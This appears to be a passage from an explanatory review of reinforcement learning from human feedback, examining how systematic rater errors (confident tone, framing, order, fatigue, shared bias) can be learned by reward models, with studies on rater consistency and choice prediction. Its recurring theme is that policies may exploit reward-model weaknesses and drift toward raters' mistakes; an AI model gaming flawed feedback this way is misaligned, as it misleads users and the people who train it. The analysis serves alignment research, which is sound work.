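# How more capable models learn and exploit the patterns in human feedback errors

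## What does it mean to treat human error as noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on human judgments of their output. People called raters compare or score responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system is then trained to earn high predicted scores. Raters make mistakes, and they contradict one another and themselves. Standard methods treat this inconsistency as random noise that will average out with enough data. But many of the mistakes follow patterns, and a model that can represent a pattern can learn it. To what extent more capable models learn and exploit these patterns is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

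A rater comparing two answers to a factual question may pick the wrong one because it sounds sure of itself while the right one hedges. There is some evidence that tone misleads raters this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the responses, and the three researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the response sounded assertive. Overall quality scores from a separate group correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

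Raters may dislike doubt more than they like confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared chosen and rejected texts in preference datasets and found that raters picked plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones, but marked down expressed uncertainty. Raters also don't always prefer a blunt answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use as their running example a real comparison of answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. The rater rejected a bare "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date, and chose an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

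When a rater picks a confident wrong answer, the dataset records the same entry whether the cause was a slip, a taste or a bias. It could be a slip if the rater was tired and would choose differently tomorrow. It could be a taste if the rater values a decisive tone and accepts some risk of error to get it. It could also be a bias, where the rater wants the true answer but the phrasing led them to misjudge which one was true. A slip calls for more labels, a taste belongs in the reward, and a bias needs correcting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taste from error by whether a task has one true label for everybody or a true label for each rater. A factual question has one true label for everybody, while a question of tone arguably doesn't, and a single score for "quality" mixes the two.

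### From comparisons to a trained model

The modern training loop goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to maximize the network's predictions. Asking a person about every step would have taken far too much time. With the network, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

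*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established for language models in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a base model on questions paired with good answers to get a starting model that follows instructions. Raters then compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, often by taking a language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Finally, the policy (the model that writes the responses) answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

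That last step has a brake. A policy that maximizes the score alone can drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. λ is the optimization pressure, and the higher it is, the less the KL penalty matters. (Liu and colleagues write the penalty weight as τ, so λ = 1/τ.) The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(λr) and then rescales. An extra point of reward, whether it came from accuracy or from a rater's mistake, makes a response about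 2.7 times as likely relative to the other responses when λ = 1, and about 20 times as likely when λ = 3.

Some newer methods skip parts of the loop. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the same assumption about how people choose. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert counts among today's main areas of innovation, replaces the raters with an automatic check, so it needs tasks where such a check is possible.

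### How the formula turns mistakes into noise

To infer rewards from choices, one has to assume something about how choices depend on rewards. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow value. If response A is better than B by 2 points, the rater picks A 98% of the time at β = 2, 73% at β = 0.5, and 50% at β = 0. Training the reward model means finding the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable. Many descriptions of RLHF leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This matters little if all raters are equally reliable, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. Halving β and doubling every reward leaves every prediction the same.

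The logistic formula above is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this assumption to many kinds of behavior, including demonstrating a task and switching a robot off. They also derive it from the weak premise that a person's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available reward. Of all the distributions that fit this premise, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least about everything else. That makes it a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about how people go wrong. But it also assumes that errors have no pattern except that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose.

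If the assumption holds, errors are even useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that they reveal how much better one response is than another, whereas a perfectly reliable rater's choices reveal only which is better. For example, if a noisy rater picks A over B 60% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, we can infer that the gap in quality is larger between A and C than between A and B.

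At any positive β, the formula cannot represent a rater who usually prefers the worse option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about a former philosophy student with a history of activism. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 80% of raters choose this wrong answer, a reward model fitted with β = 1 scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, above the correct one. Lowering β to 0.5, which assumes noisier raters, doubles the error to about 2.8 points, because noisier raters would agree this often only if the difference in reward were larger.

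### Three models of a wrong label

Research on classification, where a label names a category, has parallel terms for error, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines formally. They can be illustrated with raters who mark responses as accurate or inaccurate. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being flipped. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true category, so raters might overlook 30% of inaccurate responses but wrongly flag only 5% of accurate ones. Under instance-dependent noise, it depends on the response itself, so raters might overlook more errors when the text sounds confident.

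Christiano and colleagues built a version of symmetric noise into their original method. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most algorithms for handling bad labels assumed noise that does not depend on the item, because noise that does is hard to model.

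The distinction matters because two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can affect learning quite differently. Islam and colleagues degraded images and data records and had a pool of classifiers label the results. At low contrast, a dog's fur and snout are hard to see, and it can look like a black cat. Specks can fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 so that it resembles an 8. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when a comparable amount of noise came from unreliable labelers. Because the labelers were programs, these results are evidence about the learning methods but provide little evidence about how people err.

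### What averaging removes

Suppose raters give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, and each rater errs independently on each item. With eleven raters per item, the majority is wrong on about 8% of items. With 101 raters, it is wrong on fewer than one in ten thousand. Now suppose the same 30% comes from a shared bias, where the wrong answer sounds more confident on three items in ten and every rater chooses it. The majority is then wrong on 30% of items, however many raters there are. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because two raters agree on 58% of items when their errors are independent and on every item when the bias is shared. The dataset that averaging cannot correct therefore looks cleaner.

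Random error can't be predicted from the available data and averages out over many labels. Structured error can be predicted from the item, the rater or the situation. Chew and colleagues write a label as the truth plus a part for the item, a part for the rater and a part for the situation. An item causes error when its wording is ambiguous, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which misleads careful raters. A rater causes error when, for example, he or she rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time it appears. The situation causes error when a rater labels the same claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time.

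Averaging over many raters shrinks the error that comes from the situation, and also the error that comes from the rater if people's tendencies don't all lean the same way. It doesn't remove the error that comes from the item. Error that cancels in the average can still be predictable. A learner that can identify who wrote a label can predict the errors caused by that rater's stable habits, even if another rater has the opposite habits. Situational lapses can be partly predictable too, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists fatigue and question order among the influences on raters' choices.

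### Noise relative to a learner

Whether an error counts as random depends on the model used to predict it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that treats each day's choice separately still predicts B for the fifth day. If it gives A a 10% chance each day, it gives those four days a probability of one in ten thousand, yet its forecast for A remains 10%. The paper instead applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, which here means consistent ways of behaving. After four days, the resulting model treats route A as a habit and predicts it for the fifth.

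Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the general point with two groups of data points that overlap on a single measurement. Points in the overlap could belong to either group, so the uncertainty there looks irreducible. Adding a second measurement separates the groups cleanly.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives a way to measure this. For a given family of models that a learner can use, it defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected prediction loss that any model in the family can reach, and the usable information in some data as the amount by which access to the data lowers that loss. Suppose a learner is predicting whether a rater erred. Raters err on half of the comparisons that set a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one, and on a tenth of all others,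 with both kinds equally common. A learner that cannot represent tone sees only the overall error rate of 30%, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per label. A learner that can represent tone has 0.73 bits left, so it can use about 0.15 bits per label that the first learner has to treat as noise.

The central claim is that some of the human error a simpler learner has to treat as random has structure that a learner with more capacity, data or prior knowledge of people can find. Some error may still be unpredictable in practice, like the output of a strong pseudorandom generator, an example used in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). A secret seed fully determines the generator's output, but the output looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and has only realistic computing power. More capacity alone is also not enough, because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman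 note, a richer description of the data makes a model harder to fit and increases the amount of data it needs.

In this form the claim is nearly a truism, since a larger family of models can always match a smaller one it contains. The empirical questions are how much of raters' error is predictable and how training affects what a model does with it. A model that can predict a mistake might copy it or discount it, and the ordinary loss for a reward model favors copying because it compares predictions with raters' labels, including the mistaken ones. Evidence for the worrying version of the claim would be that richer models predict raters' errors on new items, that trained models repeat those errors more faithfully as they grow more capable, and that policies drift toward those errors under optimization. If raters changed their answers to repeated questions about as often as chance errors would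 imply, there would be little structure to learn. And if stronger models repeat fewer of a weak supervisor's mistakes, as larger models sometimes do, greater capability may be part of the remedy.

The claim would also matter less if a well-chosen β were good enough in practice, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann noise about a systematically irrational person makes the inferred reward much less accurate, but that knowing just the type of irrationality often recovers much of the lost accuracy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy-rational model can approximate many known biases if it learns β from data, and that the serious mistake is to set β too high. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small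 bias, if an adversary designs it, can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under a condition that many natural biases met in their experiments, the expected error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. These findings are compatible if most of the biases they cover weaken the link between choice and value. The Linda problem reverses that link, so no positive β puts its two answers in the right order.

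## How much of raters' inconsistency is systematic?

Nobody has a general figure for how much of raters' inconsistency is systematic. Measuring it requires several raters for each item and raters who see some items more than once, and most preference datasets lack this data. In the few suitable datasets, part of the inconsistency clearly depends on the item, the rater or the wording, but the share varies a lot with the task and the definition of error.

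### Items, raters and occasions

Chew and colleagues turned their split of error into item, rater and situation into a statistical model that they could fit to real labels:

log-odds of an error = average + item + rater + occasion

The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The occasion term represents the situation and varies from one round of labeling to the next. The fit gives a standard deviation for each term, which measures how much error rates differ between items, between raters or between rounds.

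The data come from VariErr, a set of 500 items in natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labeled the items and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged the whole pool of labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the standard deviation was 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for occasions. A typical label had an 18% chance of error. That chance rises to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average and to 22% for a comparably bad occasion.

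The item matters most, but the three terms together explain only a small part of the variation. By the usual convention for logistic models, the unexplained part has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. On that basis, items account for about 14% of the variation, raters for 2% and occasions for 1%. The remaining 83% may not all be chance, because the model has no term for a rater consistently reading a particular item in their own way, and any such differences end up in the remainder.

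Predicting which items raters will get wrong is also harder than showing that items differ. Sentence length, shared words and similar surface features predicted almost nothing. A negation in only one of the two sentences raised the odds of an error by 22%. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error that other items had, but Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the labels themselves, so this partly restates that people disagreed. A learner that understands the sentences might predict the hard items better than these crude features, but the VariErr analysis didn't test one.

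Chew and colleagues got very different results when they repeated the analysis with each rater setting their own standard, counting a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters. A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels, while a rater one standard deviation above average would reject 21%. They conclude that stable differences between people describe this dataset better than a single shared truth does, although they call the result evidence rather than proof.

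The large rater effect (1.19) may mostly reflect how strict each person was in the second round, rather than how well each person labeled in the first. When Chew and colleagues modeled how the raters judged everybody's labels, the judgments depended a lot on who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08) and hardly at all on whose label it was (0.13). Particular pairs of raters also accepted each other's labels more or less often than their general habits would predict (0.48). These estimates are rough because they come from four raters and one task. Still, strictness is a stable habit that a model could learn if it can recognize individual raters.

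### Ratings without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings, especially those about values, may not reflect the genuine preferences that a measurement model assumes exist. It borrows two ideas from the behavioral sciences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same survey question months apart gave nearly random answers on several political issues. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which is why people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score.

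Constructed preferences are more likely than non-attitudes to produce systematic errors that a model can learn, because they depend on wording and context, both of which a capable model can detect. A non-attitude contains no information about values, and if it is random it adds only noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity measure to find pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. An appendix gives 55% for PRISM with the same similarity cutoff but about 44,000 pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

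In 44 cases in PRISM, a person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation about burying geocaches at 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, which their rule nearly guarantees.

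Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters were more permissive, giving lower harm ratings on average. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of each rater's harm scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than raters in the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65.

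According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. But the 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6 to 7 points. The appendix describes a simulation of the flips that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the five came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't show how it gets 18.6% from these counts.

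A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts in a theme, not how much they vary when the rater scores the same prompt again. A rater who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones therefore gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all a 95. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could produce part of the correlation even if no rater was careless. The analysis does show that the choice of which raters to filter out can shift the average verdict in a consistent direction, but it is weak evidence that the permissive raters were the ones in error.

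Inconsistent raters may be hard to spot in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio in PluriHarms from demographics, politics, income and psychological measures, and found no effect large enough to use. In their model, the harm theme accounts for about half of the variance in the ratio, and the rater's identity accounts for about a tenth.

### Order

Raters' preferences can depend on which response is shown first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair of responses. The second response won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

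Swapping the responses removes that ambiguity. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in many languages, repeated 10% of its pairwise comparisons with the options reversed. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Even if position caused every change, it would have decided fewer than one comparison in ten. A standard reward model also scores each response separately, without information about which came first, so position bias acts as noise in its training data if the developer randomizes the order. But if the stronger model's responses usually come second, the bias adds to that model's apparent advantage.

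Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear signs in three datasets that a rater's label also depends on the previous item. Seeing a poor item could raise or lower the next score. Most of this effect should average out if each rater sees the items in a different random order.

The effect of question order is harder to average out. Adding raters wouldn't help, because everyone who uses the same form is influenced in the same way. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. People marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. The shift of seven percentage points is large, though the task was not preference labeling.

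### Framing

Classic studies in survey and decision research show that framing changes people's answers. People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether it should "allow" such advertising. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". *Annotation Sensitivity* notes that such effects are stronger for opinions than for facts, which suggests that framing would affect ratings of tone or harm more than ratings of accuracy.

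For labeling itself, the best direct test is probably the part of PluriHarms where the same people rated two wordings of one request. Ghafouri and colleagues found three such pairs, with 90 to 100 raters each. Overall, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The paper treats this as one phenomenon, but its own numbers show two:

| Request | Raters who moved more than 30 points | Mean harm, wording A | Mean harm, wording B |
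|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding safety controls in a reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

About as many people changed their ratings by a large amount on the app request as on the reactor request. On the app request, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so they would hardly affect a reward model trained on many raters. On the reactor request, the average rating fell by 15 points, which means the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction, and averaging over many raters would not remove that shift.

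It is less clear whether this is an error, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Wording A is a question about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while wording B is a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably take the first for sabotage and the second for a reckless operator, and so rate them differently.

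Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own framing survey, but it adds very little to the PluriHarms result. It had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Only two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average unless those two moved almost the whole length of the scale.

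### Fatigue

The direct evidence on fatigue comes from small tasks such as labeling tweets and images, not from comparing responses. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets over about ten weeks. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Two of the three also produced longer and longer runs of the same label, a possible sign of inattention.

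The lower agreement in later batches could come from fatigue or from the students' busier schedules, and the data can't separate the two. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Neither faster labeling nor longer tweets were associated with lower agreement.

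Larger studies are more reassuring. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowdworkers' quality stayed steady over very large numbers of small tasks, rather than declining as expected. A worker's quality on the first few tasks strongly predicted their quality much later, which supports the idea of a stable rater term. However, workers who tire or do badly may quit early, which would make the remaining ones look steadier than crowdworkers in general. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), accuracy tended to rise as people labeled more images, so practice can outweigh fatigue.

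Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual raters' accuracy over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 small photographs in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One worker improved over the first images, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked this worker because the drift was clear, so the example doesn't show how common such patterns are.

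These studies suggest that fatigue causes a modest amount of error on short, simple tasks. The results may not carry over to preference raters, who often read long responses and sometimes distressing ones.

### Errors that raters share

The near-perfect agreement among the Setswana students is a little suspicious for a task as subjective as labeling sentiment. They couldn't see one another's labels, but students who label the same tweet in the same minute may well be working side by side, and shared circumstances can make judgments more alike without making them more accurate.

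Preference raters often work for the same few vendors, with similar schedules and exposure to similar material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that if the work is distressing, the strain could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They suggest that strained raters come to favor responses that comfort the user immediately, validate without conditions and put off practical advice.

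No one has tested whether psychological strain leads raters to prefer validating responses. The paper presents no data on raters, and the evidence it cites for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Its most direct prediction is that raters will favor validating responses more as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows, but only the companies and their vendors hold the records needed to check this. Outsiders could carry out the proposed audit, which samples a model's responses to 200 prompts and measures features such as how early the validation appears. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strong on prompts about grief or loneliness and near normal on neutral questions. The planned pilot would check that the measurements work on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. Even a positive result wouldn't show that rater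 strain was the cause, since a company might have trained its chatbot to be comforting on purpose.

Suppose strained raters produce a fifth of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall rate of choosing it then rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for an evenly matched pair, and adding more raters of the same kind won't reduce that shift. The same arithmetic applies whatever causes the shift. If raters who work together also make correlated judgments, the data are less informative than they look. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation lowers precision but doesn't change the 3-point shift. These values are illustrative, and the true correlation among preference raters is unknown.

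Agreement checks miss this error and any other bias that raters share, and they make a lone rater who gets the answer right look unreliable. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons also misses these errors if the same kind of raters made those comparisons.

Filtering for agreement can even concentrate systematic errors. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each task and dropped tasks where even these were far apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Selecting for agreement is bound to raise kappa, but its effect on accuracy depends on where the errors come from.

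For example, suppose that a misleading feature fools every rater on 10% of items, and that on all other items each rater errs independently 20% of the time. With three raters and a majority vote, about 19% of the labels are wrong, and the misleading feature causes about half of these mistakes. If we keep only the items on which all three raters agree, about 19% of the labels are still wrong, but the misleading feature now causes 93% of the mistakes. The filter removes most of the independent errors but keeps all the errors caused by the misleading feature, which are easier for a model to learn.

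### Telling error from a difference in values

One objection to much of this is that raters are allowed to disagree, and that "correcting" a difference in taste would mean imposing someone else's. Abdulmumin and colleagues make this point about their own data, where most of the students' disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic enough to support both readings.

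Whether disagreement counts as error depends partly on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or represent the public, with some authority of their own to decide how a system should behave. Checking whether raters agree makes sense when they apply the designers' standards or report on facts, but not when they represent a population, since a divided population should produce divided ratings.

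Repeated and reworded items help tell the cases apart. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a set of consistency tests along these lines. Roughly, one would expect the following:

| Source of the rating | Identical item, same rater | Reworded item, same rater | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip or no opinion | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Disagree without a pattern |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Answer sometimes changes | Answer often changes | May shift together with the wording |
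| Difference in values | Answer holds | Answer holds | Disagree in a stable way |
| Shared bias | Answer holds | Answer holds if the misleading feature remains | Agree |

Repeated items also give a crude estimate of how much of the disagreement between raters is stable. If each rater slips at random on 5% of two-way choices, they will contradict their own earlier choices on about 10% of repeated items, and two raters with the same underlying views will contradict each other equally often. If two raters disagree on 30% of items but each contradicts their own choices on only 10% of repeats, slips can't account for most of the disagreement. The rest must come from stable differences, whether in values, knowledge or habit.

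VariErr offers some evidence of this kind. Raters departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous items than on other items. Yet when they reviewed their own labels two months later, their odds of rejecting a label were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. They seem to have interpreted these items in a way that made sense to them and kept to that interpretation. We would expect this from legitimate variation, although raters can also stand by a mistake.

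*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical figure in research papers, suggests that a small set of repeated labels can miss a change in a rater's standard. Two raters judged, among other things, whether passages were annoying, and each unknowingly labeled 80 of them twice. One kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67, and few of the changes involved the "annoying" label, so the repeats gave no sign of a drifting standard. But the second rater's share of "annoying" labels on one group of passages rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days, and stayed flat within each batch. Because the passages came in random order, this looks like a change of standard from one day to another, which 80 repeats were too few to detect.

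Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify someone who answers at random, but too few to rank ordinary raters. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would cost $250 in a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each.

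Consistency tests can't detect some differences between raters. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Both will answer the same way each time, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though it comes from how they read the instructions. Asking the raters what they took the word to mean would probably reveal this.

A shared bias is harder to find because the raters are consistent and agree with one another. For factual questions, a trusted answer key can expose it. Questions of taste or harm usually have no key, so the best available test is to vary the suspected feature, such as a confident tone, while keeping the content the same. If the ratings change, the feature affects them, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

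## How much seemingly random human choice can a better model predict?

Experiments on simple choices can show how much apparent noise becomes predictable with a better model. Researchers know exactly what each person saw, can give many people the same choice, and can compare a neural network with decades of theories. Much of this work uses gambles. For example, most people choose a guaranteed $0 over a coin flip to win or lose $100, although the average payoff is the same.

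### Theories and networks on the same gambles

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, collected on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. An average of 16 people judged each pair. Participants chose several times from each pair they saw and could earn a bonus based on their winnings. The models have to predict what share of choices went to each gamble in pairs they haven't seen.

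Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems to compare the main theories. Two of them give each gamble a value V:

Expected utility: V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Prospect theory: V = Σ w(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ is its probability. The function u converts money into subjective value, and w converts probabilities into decision weights, so an unlikely outcome can get more weight than its probability warrants. Both theories then use the Boltzmann formula to turn values into choice probabilities. Economists and psychologists have proposed many shapes for u and w, but Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the shapes from data. They then removed the remaining constraints step by step, ending with a network that takes in both gambles and directly outputs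 a choice probability.

| Model | What it can represent | Problems where it predicts the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | Subjective payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and w | Subjective payoffs and probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions each of u and w, weighted according to the problem | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.8% |

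The unconstrained network mispredicts the majority's choice on 15.2% of problems, compared with 18.6% for expected utility, a reduction of a bit under a fifth. Predictions of the share of people choosing each gamble improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair. A model that values each gamble separately can't represent this dependence. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so it would miss a similar dependence between responses.

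The mixture of theories does almost as well as the network. For most problems it blends two familiar versions of u and two of w, and it uses a fixed error rate when every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. So a fairly compact model captures most of the structure the network found.

The ranking depends on how much data the models have. Bourgin and colleagues report that in an earlier competition with only 90 problems, a plain network had a mean squared error of 0.074 in the predicted shares. BEAST, a psychological model that combines expected value with simulated biases such as expecting the worst outcome, had an error of 0.010. With thousands of problems, the unconstrained network predicted better than BEAST. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original on small datasets but worse on the full one.

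Prior knowledge about people can partly replace data. Bourgin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate BEAST on made-up gambles and then trained it on human choices. With 1% of the human training data, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network that started from scratch. With all the data, the two networks had nearly equal errors of about 0.0095. A learner that already knows a lot about people may therefore find patterns from a few examples that another learner would need thousands to find.

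An error of 0.0095 means the predicted share is typically off by about 10 percentage points, but some of this is sampling noise. Each share comes from about 16 people who each chose five times. Even if these were 80 independent choices, the observed share would typically differ from a true share of 50% by 5 or 6 points.

### What the large dataset taught the networks

Some of what the networks learned was probably about participants' attention rather than how people value gambles. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on choices13k and on a smaller laboratory dataset, and tested each network on both. A network trained on the laboratory data had an error of 0.005 on new laboratory problems but 0.028 on choices13k. A network trained only on choices13k had an error of 0.013 on new choices13k problems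 and 0.019 on the laboratory test problems.

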